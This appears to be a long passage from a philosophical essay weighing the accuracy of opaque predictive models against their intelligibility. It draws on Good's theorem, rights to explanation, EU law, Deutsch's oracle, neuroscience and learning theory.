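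Good's theorem concerns choices. Graham Oddie asked why anyone should do an experiment when nothing practical depends on the result. In *Conditionalization, cogency, and cognitive value* (1997), he showed that such an experiment can be worth doing if it could change what a person thinks. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, states the result in terms of accuracy: free evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of a person's degrees of belief, and usually raises it.

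This requires a way of scoring beliefs under which people expect their own probabilities to score better than any other fixed set, since otherwise they could improve their expected score by reporting something they don't believe. One such score penalises a belief by the square of its distance from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Someone who is 30 percent confident that A has a shortcut is penalised 0.49 if it has one and 0.09 if it doesn't, and so expects a penalty of 0.21. Myrvold (2010), in *Epistemic Values and the Value of Learning*, reaches a similar conclusion by requiring that people value states of belief in a stable way over time.

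An inspection can improve beliefs about a system without changing any choice. The inspector who finds only half the shortcuts never changes the buyer's choice, so the inspection has no positive value under Good's theorem. It still lowers the expected penalty on the buyer's belief about the shortcut from 0.21 to 0.19. This is a reason to inspect for a researcher who wants accurate beliefs about the system, but not for the buyer, who wants accurate predictions about patients.

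### When looking can make things worse

Free evidence helps only on average. Twelve of the 100 hospitals with the fallible inspector ended up with a much worse system because they had looked inside. Some of the theorem's assumptions are also doubtful for real inspections.

The observation has to be free, which Ahmed and Salow take to exclude any cost in money, time or lost opportunities. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes the received view that apparent exceptions to the theorem involve a hidden cost of learning.

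Good's theorem also assumes that looking leaves the options unchanged. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it, which uses it up. Probing an existing black box usually leaves it unchanged, but replacing it with a model that people can read changes the options, and the replacement may be less accurate. A hospital that insists on a readable model is asking for a replacement, so Good's theorem does not by itself justify that demand.

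The person must expect to revise their beliefs correctly and then choose the best option. Suppose the inspector finds only half the shortcuts, but the buyer trusts a clean report and picks A. Expected accuracy then falls to 87.54 percent, almost half a percentage point lower than if the buyer had picked B without looking. London worries that people read too much into intelligible models, and a buyer who does so can lose accuracy by looking.

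In the standard version of the theorem, what the person learns must be true, and the possible findings must not overlap. Ahmed and Salow show what can go wrong when findings do overlap, using a clock that has no numerals and a single hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. If the hand points at 53, a viewer can tell only that it is somewhere from 52 to 54. Two of those three numbers are even, so the glance makes the viewer two-thirds confident that the number is even when it is odd. If the hand points at an even number, the glance likewise makes the viewer two-thirds confident that it is odd, so someone about to bet on odd or even would do better not to look.

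A written report that either clears A or warns of a shortcut avoids this problem. It may be wrong about A, but the buyer can tell which report they have received and take its error rate into account. A vague impression from studying a heat map may be more like the glance at the clock. But evidence can be useful without being certain. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends Good's result to observations that only make something more or less probable. Skyrms makes clear that the extension depends on people trusting their future opinions. Someone who learned that they would be 60 percent confident after looking should be willing to be 60 percent confident now.

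Real buyers may also have no good basis for a figure like 30 percent. Many people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds, and Pettigrew shows that such preferences can lead them to pay to avoid information. People who cannot settle on a probability can instead choose the option with the best worst-case expected value, but Pettigrew points out that those who follow this rule will not always value free evidence. Such a buyer may still want an inspection, but Good's theorem does not guarantee that they should.

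### How much to pay for intelligibility

A buyer who cares solely about accuracy minds the cost of an inspection only because the same money or time might produce more accuracy if spent differently. Pettigrew notes that decision theory allows for such costs, since a person can subtract the cost of each way of gathering evidence and compare what is left.

The hospital could instead test A on 20 new patients of its own and choose it only if at least 17 predictions are correct. It would then reject A about 89 percent of the time if A relied on a shortcut, and about 7 percent of the time if A did not.

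| What the buyer does | Expected accuracy on new cases (percent) |
|---|---|
| Picks A without looking | 85.4 |
| Picks B without looking | 88.0 |
| Hires the fallible inspector, then chooses | 88.08 |
| Tries A on 20 new patients, then chooses | 90.0 |
| Hires the perfect inspector, then chooses | 90.8 |

In this example a small trial is far more useful than the fallible inspector, so a buyer who could afford only one should run the trial. That assumes the 20 patients resemble later ones and that the hospital soon learns their outcomes. To test a system that predicts whether cancer will return within five years, the hospital would have to wait five years for the results. A trial also can't detect changes that happen after it ends. For someone who wants only accuracy, inspection is most useful in cases like these, where the relevant tests are slow or impossible.

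A past record can make inspection unnecessary, which is Hausman's point about the reliable Mustang. If A had performed well at several other hospitals, the buyer might put the chance of a shortcut at 5 percent. A's expected accuracy would then be 90.9 percent, and the buyer would pick it without looking. A warning from the fallible inspector would raise the chance of a shortcut to only 13.6 percent, too little to justify switching to B. The perfect inspector would still add 0.9 points to expected accuracy.

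How much test accuracy the buyer should give up for intelligibility depends on how likely A is to use a shortcut. Suppose people can read a scorecard well enough to be sure that it has no shortcut and that its test score will hold up on new patients. If A has a 30 percent chance of using a shortcut, it can be expected to lose 6.6 points in use (0.3 × 22), so the buyer should accept a scorecard with a test score up to 6.6 points below A's 92. If the chance is 5 percent, the limit is 1.1 points.

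Alternatively, developers might be able to make A itself open to inspection by giving up some of its accuracy. With the perfect inspector, the buyer uses A only when it has no shortcut, so the change is worthwhile as long as it lowers A's accuracy in that case by less than 4 points, which keeps A above B's 88 percent. With the fallible inspector, A's expected accuracy after a clean report is only 88.12 percent, so the change is not worthwhile if it lowers that accuracy by more than about a tenth of a point.

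In both cases the buyer accepts a lower test score to get higher expected accuracy on new cases. Someone who wants only accuracy should never accept lower expected accuracy on new cases to get a model they can read.

### Understanding a system in order to improve it

Hausman thinks looking inside is especially useful when something has broken down. Friedman partly agreed, since he allowed that businessmen's answers to surveys might suggest how to revise a theory whose predictions had failed. Hausman considers this sensible but inconsistent with the rest of Friedman's position.

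Zhou and Danks also hold that engineers need to understand the causal processes inside a system to repair it or improve its performance, because knowing what the system is for, or which inputs affect its outputs, is not enough to make targeted changes. They add that understanding the causal processes helps engineers adapt a system to new uses, although existing methods almost never provide that understanding for deep neural networks.

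This seems to conflict with Zhou and Danks's claim that someone who cares only about accuracy has no reason to care about intelligibility, since better performance often just means more accuracy. The conflict disappears if the person wants a system that is accurate enough. A buyer who needs 90 percent accuracy and has a black box that will reliably deliver it needs nothing more. But no system that still makes mistakes fully satisfies a person who wants as much accuracy as possible. Their claim remains true but doesn't apply to this person, because its condition isn't met. Hurricane forecasters are in this position, because even their best model still gets storm locations wrong.

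Even then, the buyer does not need to understand the system personally. A hospital can leave that to the developers, as most drivers leave their engines to mechanics. The argument from repair is a reason to want a system that somebody can understand, which is a weaker requirement than wanting every doctor to understand it.

One could reply that developers often improve systems without understanding them any better, by collecting more data and retraining. Zhu and colleagues' results for sepsis patients offer some support. The card trained on all patients did better than the one trained only on sepsis patients, and the extra cases could account for the difference without anyone having studied the weaker card's points. The European weather centre's correction for storm strength did not require anyone to follow the original model's steps either.

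The reply shows that a model can sometimes be improved without insight into how it works. But more data helps with a shortcut only if it includes cases where the shortcut fails. If A relies on a record-keeping habit at the first hospital, another 10,000 patients from that hospital may only strengthen that reliance, while a smaller number from elsewhere could weaken it. Someone who has found the shortcut knows which patients to add. A person who has only compared scores across hospitals may work this out more slowly, or may remove the shortcut by collecting varied data without knowing it was there.

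Repair therefore makes an inspection more valuable, but only when there isn't a cheaper way to get the same result. If developers could use the inspection to find and remove the shortcut, raising A to 92 percent, the perfect inspection would be worth 4 points over B instead of 2.8. If retraining on patients from several hospitals would reach 92 percent anyway, a buyer who wanted only accuracy could skip the inspection and pay for the data.

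## The case from other goals

A buyer who wants only correct predictions has no reason to inspect a system unless doing so would improve them. People with other goals would still want to understand the system even if every prediction were right, because knowing that it is accurate wouldn't answer their questions. A patient may want to know why she is low on the waiting list for a kidney. A rejected job applicant may want to know what to do differently next year, and a neuroscientist may want to know what a group of brain cells computes.

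Zhou and Danks value accuracy and intelligibility only as means to people's goals, so they think it is a mistake to ask whether a system is intelligible without saying to whom and for what purpose. They sort people into three groups by their goals and argue that each group needs a different kind of intelligibility.

### Engineers, users and the people affected

Zhou and Danks use a face recognition system as their running example. Engineers need to know how the system produces its outputs in order to build or change it, including the learning algorithm, the training data and any later adjustments. Zhou and Danks call this causal-process intelligibility.

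Users run the system on photographs and get names back. They rarely need to know how it works, but they need to know what an identification means and when it is good enough to act on. This is function-based intelligibility, and much of the information it requires is already in the developers' design documents, if the developers tested the system properly and wrote down what they intended.

The people affected include anyone the system identifies. They can't change how it works, and at most they control some of its inputs. They need to know what about their appearance, the lighting or the camera's condition led to the match, and what change would have produced a different result. Zhou and Danks call this difference-making intelligibility.

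Someone can have this last kind without knowing how the system reaches its answers. Zhou and Danks give the example of a system whose output is *x*² − *y*². One program might square both numbers and subtract, while another might multiply (*x* + *y*) by (*x* − *y*). For *x* = 5 and *y* = 3, both give 16. A person who knows the formula can work out what any change to *x* or *y* would do without knowing which program is running. Probing with test cases can often supply this knowledge even for a deep neural network, so a black box can be intelligible to the people it affects.

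Changing an input can change a system's prediction without changing the condition being predicted. For example, a diagnostic system may report measles because a patient has a rash. Covering up the rash would change the report without curing the measles.

The groups are defined by goals, so one person can move between them. A member of the public whom the system might identify could join an agency that uses it and later start modifying the system. At each stage she would need different information. Companies often resist disclosing how their systems work, but Zhou and Danks point out that only engineers need the details that companies most want to protect.

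### When a false description helps

If we judge intelligibility by its usefulness, a false statement about a system can make it more intelligible. Zhou and Danks accept this consequence but admit it is surprising.

Suppose a company tells police officers that its face recognition system measures the distances between the eyes, nose and mouth, when it is actually a neural network that doesn't work that way. The officers correctly conclude that they need sharp photographs taken from the front, and they use the system well. Zhou and Danks argue that a slightly wrong description does no harm if its wrong implications concern only conditions the user never meets. It may even help if it fits the user's expectations better than the truth does. Ordinary simplifications work this way, since a description that leaves out detail is often not strictly true.

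But users don't know in advance which conditions they will meet. Because a beard leaves those distances unchanged, the same officers might infer that it makes no difference and then trust a bad match. A useful falsehood is safe only while someone who knows the truth monitors how people use it. Zhou and Danks themselves recommend true information as the default. Their point about useful falsehoods also applies only to people who want to understand a system in order to do something else. An engineer who only wants to know how the network works gains nothing from a false account of distances.

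### Dealing with institutions

People who live under an institution often want to challenge its decisions or get its rules changed. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, groups these aims under informed self-advocacy, which covers having a say in the rules, planning one's conduct to meet them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Zhou and Danks, by contrast, assume that people affected by a system can do little more than change its inputs.

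Her opening example is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and execute without ever telling him the charge. He could not have obeyed rules he didn't know, and he cannot contest the verdict. Her real-world example is IMPACT, a system that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. The city fired teachers partly because of their scores, and the teachers could find nobody to explain why.

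Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to an explanation from institutions that they cannot avoid and that hold power over them. On her account, a right has to protect an important interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and do so without imposing too great a burden. She thinks such institutions are neither fair nor legitimate unless people can advocate for themselves, and that people can't do this if they have to guess at the rules.

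People need different explanations for different purposes. Someone planning to apply for a loan needs to know the lender's rules and what generally leads borrowers to repay. Someone contesting a decision needs to know the rule and the reasons for it. Vredenburgh describes an applicant who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score. She may not know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that the score is a doubtful sign of it. Without the employer's reasons, she cannot argue against the decision.

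Vredenburgh asks institutions for a high-level description of the rules, rather than an explanation of every step of a calculation, and for experts, similar to welfare caseworkers, who can help people use it free of charge. An institution could keep a complex algorithm for its predictions and explain it with simpler rules. These rules have to be close to the truth, because people who act on a false explanation will change their behaviour without getting any nearer their goals. If no such rules exist, the stakes are high, and the system distributes harms or things people are entitled to, Vredenburgh would forbid the black box, which can mean giving up accuracy.

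Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (2022) starts from the community instead of the individual. He defines power as one-way control over other people's prospects, options and attitudes, and argues that using it for good ends isn't enough. The powerful must also follow proper procedures and have the right to decide. Lazar's publicity requirement is that citizens must be able to check both. He imagines a town that picks 1,000 litter constables at random, in secret, and keeps no record, so the next day none of them can prove that they are constables. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give them any authority, because nobody they stop has reason to obey.

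On this view, institutions owe explanations mainly to the political community, and a description of the decision system as a whole will often be enough. Lazar wants to know which rules the system applies, what data it learned from, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a tiny change in the input would reverse the result, and which people are responsible. Much of this concerns the organisation around a model. A government could publish the training data and name the responsible official even if no one could follow the model's calculations.

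Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, argues that an opaque algorithm with no other faults can still undermine people's autonomy, meaning their ability to shape their lives by their own plans. He imagines that all applications for government jobs go through an algorithm called GOV-1, which selects candidates more reliably than any alternative. Applicants fill in a questionnaire and receive a result. If they can't find out what counts, they don't know whether to study for another degree, look for better references or give up. A secretive human committee would undermine their autonomy in the same way, so Vaassen does not hold machines to a higher standard.

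Vaassen defines a system as opaque to people to the extent that they cannot grasp what causes its outcomes. Applicants therefore need what Zhou and Danks call difference-making intelligibility, and test queries might provide it even if GOV-1 stays in use. But applicants would gain little if the decisive factors were ones they couldn't change, such as age.

### Secrecy, gaming and simplified explanations

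Some cases in this literature involve systems that were easy to understand. Vredenburgh and Lazar both discuss Robodebt, an Australian government system that sent people notices demanding repayment of welfare benefits. It spread a person's annual income evenly over the year's fortnights. Suppose someone earned 26,000 dollars in half a year and nothing in the other half. The system would assign her 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no income and was entitled to benefits, and so calculate that she had been overpaid. The arithmetic is simple, and once campaigners publicised it, people could contest their notices. The case supports a duty to disclose rules, but it doesn't count against complex systems that are accurate.

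Disclosure can also make predictions worse. If a system predicts well because it uses a sign of the outcome, people who learn about the sign may produce it without the outcome. Vredenburgh mentions university rankings that use recreational facilities as a sign of student welfare. A university could build a sports hall to climb the ranking and leave its students no better off. She proposes telling people what causes the outcome, so that those who respond to the explanation actually improve. This may reduce gaming, but an institution that also discloses its rules cannot expect to prevent it. Someone who cares only about accuracy therefore has a reason to keep the signs secret, even though Vaassen's applicant has a reason to want them published.

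Vredenburgh and her critics also disagree about whether simplified explanations of black boxes can be accurate. Vredenburgh thinks computer scientists already have cheap methods for producing accurate ones. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, regard the leading post hoc methods as rationalisations. One of them, LIME, fits a simple formula around a single case, such as a bank's decision to refuse Steve a loan. That formula will not fit another applicant, Stacey, because a straight line can match a curve closely at one point but not everywhere.

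The curve *y* = *x*² shows how much this matters. At *x* = 1 the best-fitting line rises by 2 for each unit of *x*. It gives 1.2 at *x* = 1.1, where the true value is 1.21, but 5 at *x* = 3, where the true value is 9. If the bank's model behaves like this curve, Steve can use the line to judge the effect of a small rise in his income but not of a large one. For a large rise, he would do better to have the bank run the model again with the new income, which requires no simplified formula.

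### The legal duty to explain

The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes a legal controversy over whether this amounts to a right to explanation.

The EU Court of Justice settled much of the controversy in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer a poor credit risk. The court held that the customer had a right to know the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is sufficiently concise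 and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is very close to difference-making intelligibility. A company that regards the information as a trade secret must submit it to the regulator or the court, which weighs the competing interests.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right. When an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit and public benefits, people can demand a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must significantly affect them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules for high-risk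 systems. Article 86 covers only systems classified as high-risk, so delaying that classification could also delay the right in practice.

These laws give even a lender who cares only about accuracy a reason to care about explanations. Using the most accurate model available in this way may be unlawful if nobody can explain it to customers. But neither law requires that anyone be able to follow the model from input to output.

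### An oracle that explains nothing

Scientists and designers have goals besides prediction. In *The Theory of Everything* (1996), the physicist David Deutsch attacks instrumentalism, the view that Friedman's essay represents in economics. He imagines that an extraterrestrial scientist gives us an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of any possible experiment but provides no explanations. If theories were only tools for prediction, people with the oracle would no longer need them.

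Deutsch thinks the oracle would replace laboratories and test pilots, but people would need theories as much as before to decide what to ask it. The oracle could predict how a spaceship would perform on a test flight, but someone would first have to design the ship. If the oracle predicted an explosion on takeoff, the engineers would still have to work out how to prevent it, which would require understanding how the ship was supposed to work.

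An engineer who has many design choices to make can't replace understanding by asking about every possible design. With 100 yes-or-no choices, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible designs, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. Asking about them all would take about 40 trillion years at a billion queries a second. Deutsch makes a related point about scientific theories. Nobody tests whether eating a kilogram of grass cures a cold, because there are infinitely many ideas like it. People test the ones that seem to explain something.

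But the engineer doesn't have to try every design. If each choice affects performance independently of the others, the engineer can start from any design, reverse each choice in turn and keep the reversals that help. That takes 101 queries. If the ship explodes only when two particular choices occur together, there are 4,950 pairs to examine, which is still easy for an oracle. A computer program could run the search without anyone understanding the ship, just as natural selection produced wings by trial and error without understanding.

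Deutsch is therefore too quick to conclude that designers need explanations. Whether they do depends on the problem. Someone has to decide what counts as success and describe the possible designs in a form that the program can search. The search also needs partial successes to build on. If every design it can reach explodes in the same way, the answers don't show which designs are closer to working, and an engineer who understands combustion has a large advantage.

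Asking the oracle many questions also tends to produce explanations. An engineer might learn that the ship explodes with one valve but not with another, and only when the tank is full. The engineer then knows what makes the difference and is close to knowing why. So a search can sometimes lead to a working spaceship without an explanation, but someone who wants to know why the ship works still needs one. Deutsch thinks the purpose of science is to understand why things work as they do. He values Einstein's theory of gravity mostly for revealing the curvature of space and time, and much less for predicting the planets' positions slightly better than Newton's theory does.

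Systems that learn from records are also much weaker than the oracle, which predicts what would happen if someone intervened. Zhu and colleagues' mortality card adds 9 points for mechanical ventilation. Taking a patient off the ventilator would lower the total by 9 but could kill the patient. The card predicts who will die under the care patients usually receive, so using it to search for better treatments would turn up very bad ones.

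Deutsch concedes that people might be almost as happy with a weather oracle as with a theory if the oracle's forecasts were complete and perfect. Real forecasts are neither, so he values the explanations that come with them. For example, people who hear that tomorrow will be windy should take more precautions if the cause is a distant hurricane than if it is a nearby area of high pressure. Here the explanation helps them make further predictions correctly, so it should also appeal to someone who cares only about accuracy.

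### Better predictions of the brain, less understanding

Neuroscientists have faced a real version of Deutsch's choice. *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2020) describes two areas of research where scientists wanted models that both predicted how neurons respond and showed what the neurons compute. For years the same models did both. Then neural networks began to predict much better than those models, but the scientists who built the networks could not say what they had learned about the brain.

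One area concerns the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Researchers record signals there and translate them into commands for a cursor or a robotic arm. The first widely used method, from 1986, assumed that each neuron fires fastest for one preferred direction of movement. It multiplied each neuron's preferred direction *d* by its firing rate *r* and added up the results:

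intended movement = Σ *rᵢdᵢ*.

If a neuron that prefers "down" fires at a rate of 8 and one that prefers "left" fires at 4, the arm moves down and somewhat to the left. Anyone can see that faster firing from the second neuron would move the arm further left. The method assumed that the neurons' preferred directions were evenly spread and that each neuron's firing followed a simple curve around its own. Both assumptions were false, but the method worked surprisingly well.

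Later researchers trained a recurrent neural network, which has feedback loops, to link the recordings to movements without assuming anything about what the neurons represent. Users reached targets faster with it than with the best method of the previous generation, but nobody could describe in words how firing related to movement.

Research on vision followed the same course. Early models assumed that a cell adds up the light in some parts of its field of view and subtracts the light in others. They predicted responses to dots and bars fairly well but failed on photographs and films. A neural network trained on 25 minutes of moving images did much better. Even when trained only on random flicker, like television static, the network predicted responses to natural scenes fairly well.

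Chirimuuta judges intelligibility with a test from the philosopher Henk de Regt, which a theory passes if scientists can recognise roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. The early models pass this test and the networks fail it. She doubts that better tools for analysing networks will change this. Even if someone wrote out a network's complete equation, it would have too many terms for anyone to tell by looking what changing one would do.

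She limits her claim to systems with complex relationships that simple formulas capture poorly, and to scientists who want predictions outside controlled laboratory conditions. She accepts that elsewhere in science the same model can be both accurate and easy to understand.

The two goals often belong to different people. A paralysed patient who wants to move a robotic arm has good reason to prefer the network, while a neuroscientist who wants to know what the motor cortex computes has a reason to keep working with the older model. A laboratory can use both. Networks may also help neuroscientists indirectly. Researchers could treat one as a modest version of Deutsch's oracle and test thousands of images on it to find out which features matter to a cell. Chirimuuta reports that some researchers have already analysed the inner workings of trained networks and found new hypotheses about real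 neurons.

Chirimuuta's conclusion raises a problem similar to the one about useful falsehoods, since it is odd to say the early models provided understanding when they were wrong about the neurons. She replies that understanding doesn't require a true description. A model that copied every feature of the brain would be as baffling as the brain itself, so scientists have to simplify and distort. This is plausible for dots and bars, where the simple models came close to the truth, but less so for natural scenes, where they predicted badly and a scientist who relied on them would have a clear but false idea of the cell's behaviour.

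### Reaching the same goals without intelligibility

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argued that people want intelligibility as a means to other goals, which they can reach in other ways. She considered three such goals: justifying decisions, detecting discrimination, and reconciling human judgement with a machine's when the two disagree.

Babic and colleagues develop a version of the first point. They distinguish the reasons that moved someone to act from the reasons that count in favour of the action. An American appeals judge normally reviews the arguments in a trial judge's written opinion, not what went on in the trial judge's mind. Similarly, a patient who is low on the list for a kidney needs a justification, which might refer to how badly he needs the organ, his chance of surviving the operation, and how the other patients compare. Babic and colleagues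 think that a reliable system whose decisions people can justify in this way deserves trust even if nobody understands it.

This is right about the steps of the calculation, since Tom has no obvious use for a list of a network's parameters. But a justification has to fit the decision the system made, and checking that it does takes some knowledge of the system. Babic and colleagues describe an otherwise fair allocation algorithm that lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car, to show that people can understand a system perfectly and rightly distrust it. If the same rule were hidden in a black box, the hospital might give Tom an excellent justification based on need and survival, and neither of them would know that he had lost his place because of his car. Babic and colleagues also suggest that race should perhaps never affect the decision. Nobody can enforce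 that rule without finding out whether it does.

Their position is closer to Vredenburgh's than the two papers' titles suggest. What she calls a normative explanation is mostly a statement of the rule and the reasons for it, and she agrees that people do not usually need to know what motivated the decision-maker. They and Vredenburgh disagree mainly about whether people must also know the rule.

Krishnan's point about discrimination is stronger. As a rule of thumb, American regulators suspect discrimination when an employer hires one group at less than 80 percent of the rate at which it hires another. If a company hires 60 of 100 male applicants and 42 of 100 female applicants, the women's rate is only 70 percent of the men's. This check requires only a list of applicants and results. Investigators can also submit the same application twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and compare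 the outputs.

Neither method requires anyone to follow the model's steps, but the second reveals which inputs matter, which is already a kind of intelligibility in the broad sense. The hiring rates show a pattern but not whether there is a good reason for it. Under American law, as Vredenburgh describes it, the employer then has to justify the practice. Statistics also do little to help an individual who suspects unfair treatment. Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, failed to get a series of low-skill jobs he was qualified for. He learned from a friend that he had scored "red" on a personality test, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a complaint. Vredenburgh doubts that most people in Behm's position would have known they had anything to complain about.

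A hospital can record who turned out to be right when people and machines disagree. Suppose a doctor and a system have disagreed about 200 patients on a yes-or-no question, and the system was right about 130 of them. Because the system was right in 65 percent of their disagreements, the doctor should usually defer to it, and no explanation is needed from either.

The system's track record is a poor guide when the doctor knows something unusual about the patient. If a relative has just mentioned a drug that isn't in the patient's file, the doctor needs to know whether the system could have taken it into account, and can find out from a list of the system's inputs. Following the calculation might also help by showing how much weight a mistaken entry had received, but the hospital could also correct the entry and run the system again. Buijsman defends explanations differently, arguing that they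 lead to better decisions, which is a claim about evidence.

Krishnan's reply therefore works well against the demand to follow every step, but less well against the demand to know which inputs and rules matter. It cannot succeed when understanding something is part of the goal. The table separates such goals from those that understanding may only help people reach.

| Goal | What the person has to know | Is understanding part of the goal? |
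|---|---|---|
| Explaining a natural process | Why the process happens | Yes, but understanding the process, not the model |
| Informed self-advocacy (Vredenburgh) | The rules and the reasons for them | Yes |
| Power that citizens can check (Lazar) | Who decided, by what rules and on what evidence | Yes, for the decision system as a whole |
| Autonomy (Vaassen) | What would change the result | Yes, if autonomy means acting on such knowledge |
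| Justifying a decision | Good reasons, and that they fit what the system did | Partly |
| Detecting discrimination | Results for each group | No, but it may help |
| Settling disagreements with a machine | Who has been right before, and what the machine takes into account | Only knowledge of the inputs |
| Designing or repairing something | Which changes work | No, but it often helps |

Building understanding into a goal protects the argument from Krishnan's reply, but people can then ask why the goal matters. Lazar imagines someone who takes every decision from a horoscope and happens to do very well. He thinks this person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and knows why they are right. This won't persuade a reader who cares only about how well the person's life goes. There is a similar dispute about rights. *No right to an explanation* argues that people have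 no right to an explanation in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. Even if that is correct, people may want explanations and reasonably prefer institutions that provide them.

Most of the people in these arguments could get what they want from a black box if its owner disclosed the inputs, the rules it approximates and the effect of changing a person's data. Their goals conflict with accuracy when no simple description of the most accurate system is close enough to the truth, or when people would exploit the description. In those cases an applicant can prefer a slightly less accurate system that she understands without being mistaken about accuracy, because she is giving up some of it for something else she wants.

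## Does requiring intelligibility lower accuracy?

Someone who wants only accuracy has a reason to oppose intelligibility only if it makes predictions worse. Zhou and Danks describe a simple argument that it does: the best intelligible model cannot be more accurate than the best model overall, and it will usually be less accurate because intelligible models are only a small share of those available.

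The first claim is a matter of logic, but it allows for a tie, since the best model overall may itself be intelligible. The second claim is a guess about which kind of model is best, and the small share of models that are intelligible is poor evidence for it. For example, the formula that works for a ball falling in a vacuum is short, even though almost all the formulas one could write for it are long.

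The argument is also based on comparing the best models that exist, which developers rarely have. They have whatever model their learning method found from a limited number of cases, and that can change the result.

### Two sources of error

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, avoid having to define intelligibility. They assume only that someone can sort models into intelligible and unintelligible ones without looking at the training data. Requiring intelligibility then means shrinking the model class, the set of models that a learning method may choose from. They split the error of the model that comes out into two parts:

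error of the learned model = approximation error + estimation error.

Approximation error is the error of the best model in the class. Estimation error is the extra error that results when limited data leads the learner to pick a different model. A large class contains many models that fit the training cases by luck, and the learner may pick one of those.

The simple argument is only about approximation error. Shrinking the class can raise that error or leave it unchanged, but it can't reduce it. Estimation error often falls, because a smaller class offers fewer lucky fits. The total can therefore go either way, as in this invented example:

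| Error (percent) | Approximation | Estimation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little data, full class | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Little data, intelligible class | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Much data, full class | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Much data, intelligible class | 8 | 0.1 | 8.1 |

Requiring an intelligible model reduces a hospital's errors by 300 per 10,000 predictions when it has little data, but increases them by 260 when it has a lot. The best model in each class is the same regardless of the amount of data.

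How much data counts as "much" depends on how flexible the full class is. One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of cases for which a class can reproduce every possible pattern of outcomes. For example, the class of rules that predict death for every patient above some age has a VC dimension of 1. Such a rule can fit any single patient, whether that patient lived or died, but no such rule can fit two patients if the younger died and the older survived. If a class can reproduce any pattern of outcomes in the training data, a perfect fit is no evidence that the model has learned anything.

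For a learner that picks the model with the fewest training errors, estimation error is, with probability 1 − *δ*, at most a constant times

√((VC dimension + log(1/*δ*)) / number of training cases).

Quadrupling the data halves this limit. Once the training cases far outnumber the VC dimension of the full class, its estimation error is close to zero, so shrinking the class can barely reduce that error. Almost any rise in approximation error then increases the total error.

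A smaller class of models isn't always more accurate, even when data are limited. If the full class contains a nearly perfect model, its estimation error can shrink in proportion to *C*/*m* instead of √(*C*/*m*), where *C* measures flexibility and *m* is the number of training cases. Suppose there are 10,000 cases, and *C* is 100 for the full class and 25 for the intelligible one. Ignoring constants, the upper limit on estimation error is 1 percent for the full class, but 5 percent for the intelligible class if it contains no nearly perfect model. Actual errors may be lower, but these limits show why an intelligible class is at a particular disadvantage on tasks where perfect prediction is possible in principle.

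Dziugaite and colleagues use this analysis to reconcile findings that intelligible models are less accurate with findings that they are equally or more accurate. Both findings can be right because the researchers worked on different tasks with different amounts of data.

The analysis holds the data fixed, but developers can often improve their data. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) describes a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York City. The records included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and information on underground cables going back to the 1880s. Complicated methods did no better than logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. Because the power company's engineers could read the simpler model, they could point out problems in the data, and correcting these made the predictions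 more accurate. This is one project, described by someone who has long argued for readable models, but it shows a benefit that a comparison on fixed data would not measure.

### When the intelligible model is hard to find

Requiring intelligibility can also make learning slower, sometimes hopelessly so. Dziugaite and colleagues borrow an example from the theory of computation. Suppose the true rule for diagnosing a disease is

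(fever and rash) or (cough and fatigue) or (swelling and no itching).

A doctor can easily read a rule written as three lists of symptoms joined by "or". But no method that has to write its answer in this form can reliably learn such rules in a reasonable time, unless two classes of computing problem called RP and NP turn out to be the same, which most computer scientists doubt. A reasonable time here is one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of possible symptoms.

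The task becomes easy if the answer may take another form. The same rule is equivalent to a chain of conditions joined by "and", where each condition takes one item from each list:

(fever or cough or swelling) and (fever or cough or no itching) and ...

With two items in each list, there are eight such conditions. A learner that isn't given the lists can start with every possible triple of symptoms and strike out any triple that fails for a patient who has the disease. With 20 symptoms, each present or absent, there are 40³ = 64,000 triples, which a computer can check quickly. The remaining chain can predict very well, but it may contain thousands of conditions, which a doctor would struggle to read.

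In this example the intelligible class contains a perfect model, so its approximation error is zero. A hospital that insisted on the short form could still get worse predictions, because nobody could find the short rule in time. The long form also has a drawback, since the number of cases guaranteed to be enough grows with the cube of the number of symptoms instead of in proportion to it.

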